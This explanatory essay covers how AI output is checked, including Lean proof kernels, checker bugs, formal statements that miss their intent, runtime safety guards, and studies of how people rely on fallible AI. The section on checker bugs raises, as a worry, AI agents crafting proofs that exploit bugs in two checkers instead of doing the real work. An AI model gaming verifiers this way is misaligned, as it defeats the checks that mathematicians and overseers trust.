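Mathematics comes closest to a perfect check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Such proofs have too many steps for people to check by hand, so mathematicians use software called proof assistants, the most popular of which is Lean.

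A Lean user states a theorem in Lean's formal language and then writes a proof. A small program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a professor or a language model with a terrible record.

Writing formal proofs used to be slow. People needed about 20 years of combined work to formalise the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In September 2026, according to Hales, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days and ran to 13 million lines.

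Checking a proof is much faster than writing one. One checker takes about 100 seconds to check Lean's main library, which has 2.5 million lines. Very large proofs are harder to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that an ordinary computer ran out of memory while checking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. Even so, this took very little effort compared with having mathematicians read 13 million lines.

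In the cost rule, *c* is small and *d* is very close to 1, so a check is worthwhile even when errors are rare. People don't need to know when the language model makes mistakes, but they still have to trust the checker and trust that the formal statement matches the one they meant.

### Bugs in the checker

The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted even though it was invalid. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, which could make it accept a proof of a contradiction. De Moura and colleagues had a fix ready an hour after someone reported the bug.

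Lean's users can also run proofs through checkers written by other people, in the hope that the checkers won't share bugs. The false disproof had also passed one of these, nanoda. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) takes this as a reason to doubt such checkers, and reports no known case of an independent checker catching an error that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura replies that the copy of nanoda was a week old and had a separate bug, which its developers had since corrected. Users therefore need current versions of both checkers, but the second one still adds protection.

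De Moura is right that a false proof had to get past two different bugs. However, the disproof was built so that the part the kernel skipped was also one that the old nanoda would accept. The chance that two programs fail together by accident is a poor guide to whether both will accept a proof that someone, or some AI system, has designed to exploit bugs in both. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, mentions the worry that AI agents might exploit such bugs instead of doing the work, but has not seen an agent do so without being asked.

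Lean's developers responded by proving things about the checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Anthropic's Claude models wrote under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. If set theory is consistent, con-leche's method therefore cannot accept a contradiction. There could still be a bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program, or in the software it runs on. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another programming language, because that version is unlikely to be affected by the same bug. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

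Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) accepts results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority", because the reader has not followed the argument. That is fair, although this authority is unusually open to inspection. Anyone with a large enough computer can run several checkers on the same proof, and the checkers' developers can say quite precisely where undiscovered bugs could remain.

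### Checking the right statement

The kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement, though it would reject any proof of it.

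A misstatement that is false is therefore fairly harmless. One that is true but easier to prove than the intended theorem is more dangerous, because it may have a valid proof. For example, if a definition is so flawed that no object fits it, every claim about "all" such objects is true.

An expert can usually tell whether a short statement is right by reading it, but some statements depend on a great many definitions. The theorem classifying finite simple groups now has a formal proof whose statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions. By November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded, presumably because a mistake in one would probably have made the theorem false.

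### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

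About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but Xena confirms that the three withdrawn papers had none. OpenAI had warned in its notes on the release, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

The withdrawals are hardly any evidence that Lean kept errors out of the papers that used it. All three came from a single error, and about 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so the error had a better than even chance of occurring among those papers even if Lean made no difference. The reason to trust the formal proofs is that the kernel has checked every step.

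Readers also have to find out what the code proves. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who took the presence of code as a sign that Lean had checked the main result would have been wrong about 13% of the time.

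*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported four days after the release that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had repaired 14 other papers, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer consider normal for research mathematics. A month later, Xena noted that people had still not run the necessary tests on many of the papers, though it saw no reason to expect failures.

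### A true theorem with an unchecked argument

A formal proof can show that a theorem is true without showing that the informal proof it was translated from is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 with a wrong proof, which factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)². When they asked the model to translate the proof into Lean, it found the correct factors and produced a proof that Lean accepted. Someone who saw only this result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

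Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and formal versions of OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. At one point, the written version controls a function using four more derivatives of another function than appear in the result, while the closest formal version needs five more. The researchers take no position on whether the written argument is correct, but they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem.

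So whether the check warrants trust depends on which result someone relies on. A mathematician who needs only the theorem can use it, but one who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in another problem has to check that estimate separately, because Lean has verified only the weaker version.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer can faithfully translate every possible mathematical text, because resolving the ambiguities of ordinary language is in general harder than the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop). This result concerns all texts at once, so people can still compare one paper with one formal proof, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

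### Surrounding AI with simpler guards

Few systems produce outputs that a computer can prove correct, but it may be enough to show that an output is not dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two ways of arguing that a system containing AI is safe. The "trustworthiness perspective" relies on confidence in the AI itself, gained through careful training, internal restrictions and automated examination. The "dependability perspective", which they favour, minimises trust in the AI and surrounds it with simpler guards that monitor what it does and intervene when it breaks a rule. They think many systems will need some of each.

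Their preference follows from how AI systems are developed. Engineers who build a conventional flight-control system can argue from its design that it will behave safely in every circumstance they expect. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this kind of understanding infeasible for machine learning because a network's behaviour comes from training on a limited set of examples. Developers hope that a network that does well on these examples will do well on similar cases, but they have no strong way to guarantee it.

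A guard needs a much weaker guarantee, because it only has to check that the system is behaving safely in the circumstances that actually arise. Suppose an AI system flies a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can take over if the drone reaches the boundary. If engineers can show that both systems work, they can trust the drone to stay inside without knowing what might make the AI fly towards the edge.

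The engineers do have to know what the guard should prevent. A guard that watches the boundary will not stop the drone from hitting a tree inside it. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the method depends on well-defined safety requirements, since otherwise nobody could say when the guard should intervene. For a system with one job, developers can often work out these requirements by considering what a careless or malicious person might do in its place. Bloomfield and Rushby think Microsoft should have foreseen what happened to Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter. Hostile users taught it to make racist remarks in less than a day. Working out the requirements is much harder for a general-purpose language model, because developers have to consider every job that people might give it.

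### When the guard has to perceive the world

Checking the output is harder for a self-driving car. A conventional program can check whether a planned manoeuvre would bring the car too close to a pedestrian, but it needs the pedestrian's position to do so. If an AI system supplies the wrong position, the program may approve a dangerous manoeuvre.

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. In that time the software switched several times between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unidentified object, so it never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby say that newer cars combine their sensor data better, but that nobody knows how to guarantee that the result is accurate. Waymo's cars pose the same difficulty with closed freeway lanes. The rule against entering one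 is easy to state, but a guard can enforce it only if it recognises the cones and signs.

One option is a guard that detects less but doesn't use AI, such as radar connected to an emergency brake. Engineers can understand this kind of guard, but it is crude. It may brake hard unnecessarily, and it prevents only some accidents. In tests that Bloomfield and Rushby cite, the emergency brakes on current cars were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions.

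Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using several simple guards, each suited to particular conditions. Short-range radar might work well in traffic, while cameras that look further ahead would suit a fast road. The system then has to recognise which conditions the car is in and choose the guard, though this may be simple enough to do without AI. Another option is to make the job easier, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track so that it has no other traffic to recognise.

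Engineers can also let the guard use AI of a different design. But as with separately written programs, nobody can feasibly show that the guard and the system it checks will fail independently, and the engineers again depend on a component whose failures they cannot describe.

### Checks that people skip

People are responsible for much of the checking of AI output, but they do not always do it, even when it is easy. Looking up a legal case takes a few minutes, but in 2023 lawyers in the New York lawsuit Mata v. Avianca filed a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

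The cost rule favoured checking, because it took little effort and the possible loss was large. But the lawyer who had done the research told the court he had not realised that ChatGPT could make cases up, so in effect he put *p* at zero. Anyone can look up a case without knowing how language models fail, but someone who has never heard that these models invent cases has little reason to do so.

Knowing about the failure mode is not always enough either. Courts have since penalised many more lawyers for invented citations, long after the problem became notorious. This may be partly because other people bear much of the loss. Opposing lawyers and the judge have to spend time searching for cases that do not exist, so a hurried lawyer who doubts anyone will notice may see little to gain from checking.

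### Reviewing code that AI has written

Checking software takes more effort than checking a citation. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks on their own open-source projects when they were allowed to use AI tools. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent some of their time reading and correcting its code. Programmers may do better with newer tools than those of early 2025, but the trial shows that reviewing code can use up the time that AI saves in writing it.

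How much review a piece of code needs also depends on what happens to it next. In *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents*, Pranav V, Sharma and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI agent that writes a small correction to a program. If a developer reads the correction before accepting it, the main questions are whether it works and whether it fits the surrounding code. If the agent adds the correction without review, how severe a failure could be matters more, because a subtle mistake may go unnoticed until the program fails in use.

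Teams of agents make review harder because they build on each other's work. In another of the paper's examples, a developer approves an agent's design for a program and never rereads it, while other agents write code that depends on it. An assumption that was harmless while the agents discussed the design may then affect the whole program. A developer who checks only the latest code still relies on the design, perhaps without realising it.

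A reviewer can also approve work without understanding it. Lumbroso (2026) observes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that some coding agents ask a person to approve each command before it runs, though the person cannot realistically work out its consequences in the time available. A company that counts only approvals cannot distinguish a careful reviewer from one who always clicks "yes".

Lumbroso proposes that agents record, for every important choice, what would have led them to choose differently. For example, an agent might report that it kept the newer of two conflicting versions of a file because the older one refers to a part of the program that no longer exists. A reviewer can check this and, if it is false, would know to prefer the older version. The agent's reason may be invented, but the reviewer has a specific claim to test. This could help reviewers catch a larger share of errors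 without adding much work. The evidence comes mainly from Lumbroso's own projects, with no comparison group, so how well the idea works in general is unknown.

Records also matter because reviewers' own errors can have a pattern. Lumbroso cites a study of criminal sentencing in Virginia, where judges received a risk score for each offender and could decide how to use it. They used this discretion differently by race, even when the scores were the same. This pattern became visible only when researchers analysed many sentences together.

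### More output than people can check

AI can produce work faster than people can review it. Suppose a clerk can read 1,000 claims a month. When system C decides 1,000 claims a month, the clerk can catch all 50 errors. If the insurer uses the system to expand to 10,000 claims and its accuracy stays the same, the clerk can read only a tenth of them, and about 450 of the 500 errors get through.

Lumbroso describes a similar shift in software, where the bottleneck is moving from writing code to supervising the systems that write it. Research could go the same way. If AI helps scientists think of hypotheses faster than they can test them, untested hypotheses will build up.

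When there is a backlog of hypotheses, testing one takes a scientist's time away from testing others, so it becomes more valuable to know where errors are likely. A laboratory that can test only a tenth of its hypotheses gains a good deal from knowing which kinds its AI system usually gets wrong.

### Knowing how the checker fails

When a checker verifies a system's output, we need to characterise the checker's failures instead of the system's. This is often an improvement. Lean's kernel is a small program with a single task, and its developers can say what it checks, what it cannot check, and where a bug might remain. Nobody can do this for the language model that wrote the proof. The drone's boundary guard is similar, because engineers can describe a navigation system's failures far more easily than a neural network's.

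Checking a system's output is a much less useful substitute for knowing how it fails when the checker is as hard to understand as the system. If a guard uses AI to recognise pedestrians, its users need to know when it will miss one. Likewise, if a second language model reviews the first, users need to know when the reviewer will miss errors.

A human checker falls in between. To measure how many errors a clerk catches, the insurer can secretly mix 50 wrong decisions into the clerk's usual work. If the clerk catches 45, then *d* is about 0.9. But the insurer can plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and the clerk may do much worse on others. To look for those, the insurer can have a second clerk decide a random sample of the approved claims without seeing the first clerk's verdict. This will reveal any kind of error that the first clerk often misses, provided the second clerk doesn't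 miss it too.

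## Do people rely better on a system whose errors follow a pattern?

The calculations so far assume that people make the best use of what they know. If system B fails on handwritten claims, the insurer sends those claims to a clerk and relies on the system for the rest. A real handler might never notice the pattern, or might notice it and stop using the system altogether. Researchers have studied this mostly by having volunteers work with a machine designed to fail in a particular way.

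### Early experiments with faulty machines

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had people run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, where they could set the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. In some sessions the pump missed its target by a constant amount, and in others by an amount that kept changing. A small, unpredictable error reduced trust more than a large constant one, which makes sense because an operator can allow for a constant error when setting the target.

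Operators used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they didn't. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. Any sign of incompetence reduced their trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's performance. Humphreys similarly thinks we should lose confidence in Roger after the hippopotamus. Distrust in one function of a component spread to another of its functions, but not to independent parts of the plant.

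Researchers in Japan later repeated the experiment. On a 100-point scale, average trust in the pump was 83 when its display was accurate, 79 when the display always read 10% too high, and 75 when the display's error varied at random. Only the difference between 83 and 75 was statistically significant, and the analysis covered nine students, so the result is weak evidence that people prefer constant errors to variable ones.

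In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003), people looked at slides of terrain and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it err, they distrusted even reliable aids unless someone had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve their trust. Knowing why an aid errs can make its errors seem less alarming, but does not by itself show how often it errs or on which slides.

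### A game with an unreliable assistant

*Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studied whether people can learn where an AI system fails. In each version of the experiment, 25 online workers inspected objects on an imaginary assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to label each object defective. The worker could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. Accepting earned the worker 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. Pressing the button earned nothing.

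The rule for which objects were defective was random, and workers were not supposed to learn it. They could do well only by learning Marvin's *error boundary*, which separates the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is wrong about an object, accepting its recommendation earns an average of

4(1 − *p*) − 16*p* = 4 − 20*p* cents

This is positive only when *p* is below 20%, the same threshold at which the insurer should start sending claims to the clerk.

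For one worker, Marvin always failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but still accepted its advice on small blue ones. After more losses, the worker overrode it on the blue ones too, then made a mistake on a red one, and only then seemed to realise that colour was irrelevant. Most of this worker's mistakes came before round 45. The first rule was too narrow, and each small circle it left out cost 16 cents. A rule that was too broad, such as distrusting Marvin on all small objects, would have cost only 4 cents in missed earnings on each extra object.

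Simple error boundaries were easier to learn. Teams scored higher when Marvin failed on red squares, for example, than when it failed on both red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, because the workers had more possible rules to consider. But with the number of features fixed, scores rose when the rule had more conditions, as in "small red squares" instead of "red squares", because Marvin's errors were then more specific.

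Bansal and colleagues also varied how strictly Marvin followed its rule. The table adds what a worker would earn on average by accepting Marvin's advice on objects outside the rule.

| Marvin's errors on objects that fit the rule | Marvin's errors on other objects | Average gain from accepting on other objects | Workers choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
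| 85% | None | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | None | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

Workers could learn a rule that had exceptions, though more exceptions made this harder. They made hardly any progress when Marvin also made errors outside the rule. A worker who had found the right rule would then still sometimes lose 16 cents on an object that seemed safe, and might reasonably conclude that the rule was wrong. Learning the rule also brought less benefit, because accepting Marvin's advice on objects outside the rule earned only a quarter as much.

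The experiment probably overstates how well people learn. The researchers discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove those who weren't trying, but some of them may have tried and failed to find the pattern. Workers also found out after every decision whether it was right, whereas a claims handler may hear about a wrong refusal months later, or never if the customer doesn't complain.

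### What a pattern is worth

Under the payments in Marvin's game, a worker using system A should accept every recommendation, because the system's errors have no pattern, and would earn an average of 4 − 20 × 0.05 = 3 cents per object. A worker who knows the pattern in system B's errors would accept only the 95% of recommendations that are right and earn an average of 3.8 cents per object. With system C, a worker would earn 3 cents, as with A, until somebody found the pattern in its errors.

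Knowing the pattern is therefore worth 0.8 cents per object. A worker who gives up on system A after seeing a few errors and presses the button every time loses the whole 3 cents. When errors are rare and unpredictable, persuading people to tolerate them may matter more than helping them look for a pattern.

A recognisable pattern can also make up for lower accuracy. If a system were right on only 76% of objects but workers knew exactly where it failed, they would earn 0.76 × 4, or 3.04 cents per object, slightly more than with system A. Bansal and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider giving up a little accuracy for errors that people can learn to anticipate. This comparison favours the less accurate system because it ignores the time people spend pressing the button and assumes they never forget the rule.

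A pattern in errors is useful only if people can see the features that define it, and users sometimes see features that developers cannot. For example, a doctor may know that a patient doesn't take the prescribed pills, a fact missing from the hospital's records. The doctor may then be able to predict an error that the system's developers could not.

### Telling people where the AI fails

If a developer already knows the pattern, users don't have to discover it through their own mistakes. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether telling users the pattern improves their decisions. They gave each of 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images, or identifying birds. Some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw warnings about the kinds of case where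 the AI usually failed. For example, users might be told that the AI was 20% accurate on this type of review, or that it confused two species 80% of the time.

The AI's answers were prepared in advance so that everyone saw the same number of errors. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary cases but only 3 of the 10 difficult ones.

| Task | Difficult cases | Accuracy with AI and warnings, compared with working alone | Compared with AI but no warnings |
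|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Reviews under 50 words, or with more than three exclamation marks | Higher, by 6 to 22 percentage points | No significant difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers, meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Birds | Two species of wren, two of woodpecker | Higher, by up to 16 points | No significant difference |

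The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. People with warnings did better than people working alone on two of the three tasks, but this comparison also includes the benefit of having an AI at all. The last column isolates the effect of the warnings and shows no significant improvement in overall accuracy. With only about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

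The warnings did help with the woodpeckers. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings accepted its errors, and so did worse on these birds than people working alone. Those who also saw the warnings avoided this. On the satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, so people needed little help to spot the AI's errors.

On the difficult hotel reviews, the warnings made no significant difference. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still didn't know whether to override it. But each review was either genuine or fake, so anyone told that the AI was 20% accurate on a certain type of review could have reversed its answers and been right 80% of the time. Doing this on all ten difficult reviews would have raised the number of right answers from three to seven. Telling people the AI's accuracy apparently wasn't enough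 to make them reverse its answers, and instructing them to do so might have worked better.

Cabrera and colleagues also report that warnings led people to rely more on the AI in ordinary cases, which carried no warning. They consider this effect more consistent than the correction of errors. Relying more on the AI helped here because it was right in 95% of those cases. But the evidence for the effect is weaker than their discussion suggests. In ordinary cases, people with warnings did significantly better than people working alone, but the reported tests don't show that they did significantly better than people who had the AI without warnings.

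People reported similar trust in the AI with and without the warnings. A company that relied on a satisfaction survey could therefore miss a change in how its staff use a system. One person who saw no warnings noticed that the AI usually identified the general type of bird but might get the exact species wrong. This description is more useful than the two official warnings because it could also apply to birds the warnings didn't cover.

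### Guessing where a language model will fail

Developers can't write a warning for every kind of question people might ask a language model, so users have to guess where it will fail. Schneier and Sanders doubt the obvious guess, that it will fail on questions users would find difficult themselves. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, compared people's sense of difficulty with the performance of several families of models on tasks such as addition and anagrams.

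The models made more errors on questions that people found harder, but no questions were so easy that a user could safely assume the answer would be right. Larger models with more training in following instructions also attempted more of the questions that earlier models had avoided. They often gave plausible but wrong answers, which the people checking them frequently missed. If a user has an expert check only the answers to difficult questions, errors on the easy ones will get through.

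People also judge a model by what they have already seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from a model's success or failure on one question to how it will do on another. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models did not always succeed where people expected them to. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it.

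An insurance example shows how this can happen. Suppose half of 1,000 claims are simple and half are complex. A weaker system is right on 99% of the simple claims and 60% of the complex ones. The handler sees it fail on complex claims and sends all of those to the clerk, so only 5 of its errors get through. A stronger system is right on 95% of the simple claims and 99% of the complex ones. The handler sees it decide complex claims correctly, assumes it can be trusted with simple ones, and relies on it for everything, so 30 of its errors get through.

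| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 1,000 claims | 79.5% | 97% |
| Claims sent to the clerk | 500 | 0 |
| Errors that get through | 5 | 30 |
| Total cost if an error costs 1 | 105 | 30 |
| Total cost if an error costs 10 | 150 | 300 |

The stronger system is good value when errors cost little, because it saves the clerk's time. When errors are expensive, it costs twice as much as the weak one, even though it is far more accurate. The handler could halve this cost by sending the simple claims to the clerk, but few people would think to do this.

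Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make many fewer errors on such tasks, but the mismatch with human expectations has lasted longer. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) still treat it as a central problem for users and test how people react to it.

### Do errors on easy tasks put people off?

Anthis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people judged a system less accurate if it failed at something easy than if it failed at something hard. They therefore expected errors on easy tasks to make people rely less on an AI tool. They registered this prediction in advance and tested it on 577 American adults.

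Each person first watched an AI tool attempt to draw ten diagrams from written instructions and fail on one, three or five of them. In half of the groups it failed on the simplest diagrams, and in the other half on the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, and could win 50 cents each time it succeeded. A computer drew a random price for each diagram, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. With this method, people do best by bidding what they think using the tool is worth.

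People who had seen more errors bid less, as expected.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid that matches the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column shows what people would bid if they expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate and cared only about their average winnings. Their actual bids were lower and much closer together. Raising the error rate from 10% to 50% should have reduced bids by 20 cents but reduced them by only about 6. Some caution was reasonable, because people now had to write the instructions themselves and might do it badly. Even so, they seem to have given too little weight to how often the tool had failed.

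The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a small difference that could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. People who follow the subject may already expect AI to fail at simple things.

The average bid measures how much people relied on the tool, not whether they relied on it for the right diagrams. Someone who had seen it fail on simple diagrams could sensibly bid less for those and more for complex ones, which might leave the average unchanged. So the result shows that an odd pattern of errors doesn't necessarily make people rely on a tool less, but it doesn't show that they used the pattern well.

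Anthis and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing *alignment*, whether a tool fails where users expect, from *clarity*, how sure users are about what it can do. A calculator has little in common with a person, but people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it does. Both patterns in the experiment were fairly easy to see because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty. The researchers expect errors linked to something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters in a label, to reduce reliance more than errors that are merely surprising.

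The results from Marvin's game support this view. Workers learned arbitrary rules about coloured shapes but made little progress when errors also occurred outside the rule. Direct evidence is still scarce. *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper, notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error.

### Warnings that people can use

Cabrera and colleagues recommend that descriptions of an AI's failures be simple, suggest what the user should do, and cover only failures that are common or serious. If warnings appear too often, people begin to ignore them. A good warning for system B would be: "This system misreads handwritten dates. Send any claim with handwriting to the clerk." A handler can recognise such a claim at a glance and doesn't have to work out what to do about it. The insurer must revise the warning whenever an update changes where the system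 fails.

The insurer can't give this kind of warning for system A, but a description of its errors can still help the handler. The insurer could explain that about one decision in 20 is wrong, that the errors have no pattern, and that a claim should go to the clerk only if a wrong decision would cost more than 4. The handler would then have less reason to abandon the system after several errors in one morning, or to invent a rule from three errors that happened to involve blue cars.

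Explaining how a system works is a poor substitute for telling people where it fails. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI writing assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Some had read a description of what the assistant did, and others had read how it worked. The second group understood the system better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The study was small, but Dzindolet and colleagues also found that explanations increased unwarranted reliance.

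Explanations of individual answers can have a similar effect. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) reports an experiment in which about 100 people per condition judged reviews or answered questions from a law school admission test. Adding explanations to the AI's answers and confidence scores did not significantly improve people's accuracy. On two of the three sets of questions, explaining only the AI's preferred answer made people's decisions worse when that answer was wrong. Such an explanation gives users reasons to accept an answer even when they need a reason to doubt it.

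### When an accurate warning makes things worse

A correct description of one failure mode can still do harm if people assume the AI has no others. Cabrera and colleagues tested an AI that was nearly always right on cases without a warning, so relying on it more in those cases was likely to help. Their experiment cannot show what happens if the AI also has a serious failure mode that nobody has found.

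Suppose system B makes 20 errors on typed claims in addition to its 50 on handwritten ones, and the insurer doesn't know about the 20. An error on a handwritten claim costs 1 and an error on a typed claim costs 50. At first the clerk rereads a random fifth of all claims. After the insurer learns that the system makes errors on handwritten claims, the clerk rereads all of those but only one in 20 of the rest.

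| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting errors that get through | 40 | 0 |
| Other errors that get through | 16 | 19 |
| Cost of those errors | 840 | 950 |
| Cost of the clerk | 40 | About 20 |
| Total cost | 880 | About 970 |

The warning is accurate, and the clerk catches 51 errors instead of 14 while doing half as much work. The insurer still loses more money, because the clerk now checks fewer of the claims that contain the expensive errors. The insurer would probably consider the new arrangement a success, since the errors it knows about have disappeared.

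It could avoid this by using the clerk's saved time to keep rereading a fifth of the typed claims. The clerk would then read 240 claims at a cost of 48, and 16 of the expensive errors would get through, for a total cost of about 850. The warning could also include how many typed claims the insurer has tested and how many errors it found, so that the handler doesn't mistake a lack of warnings for evidence that a claim is safe.
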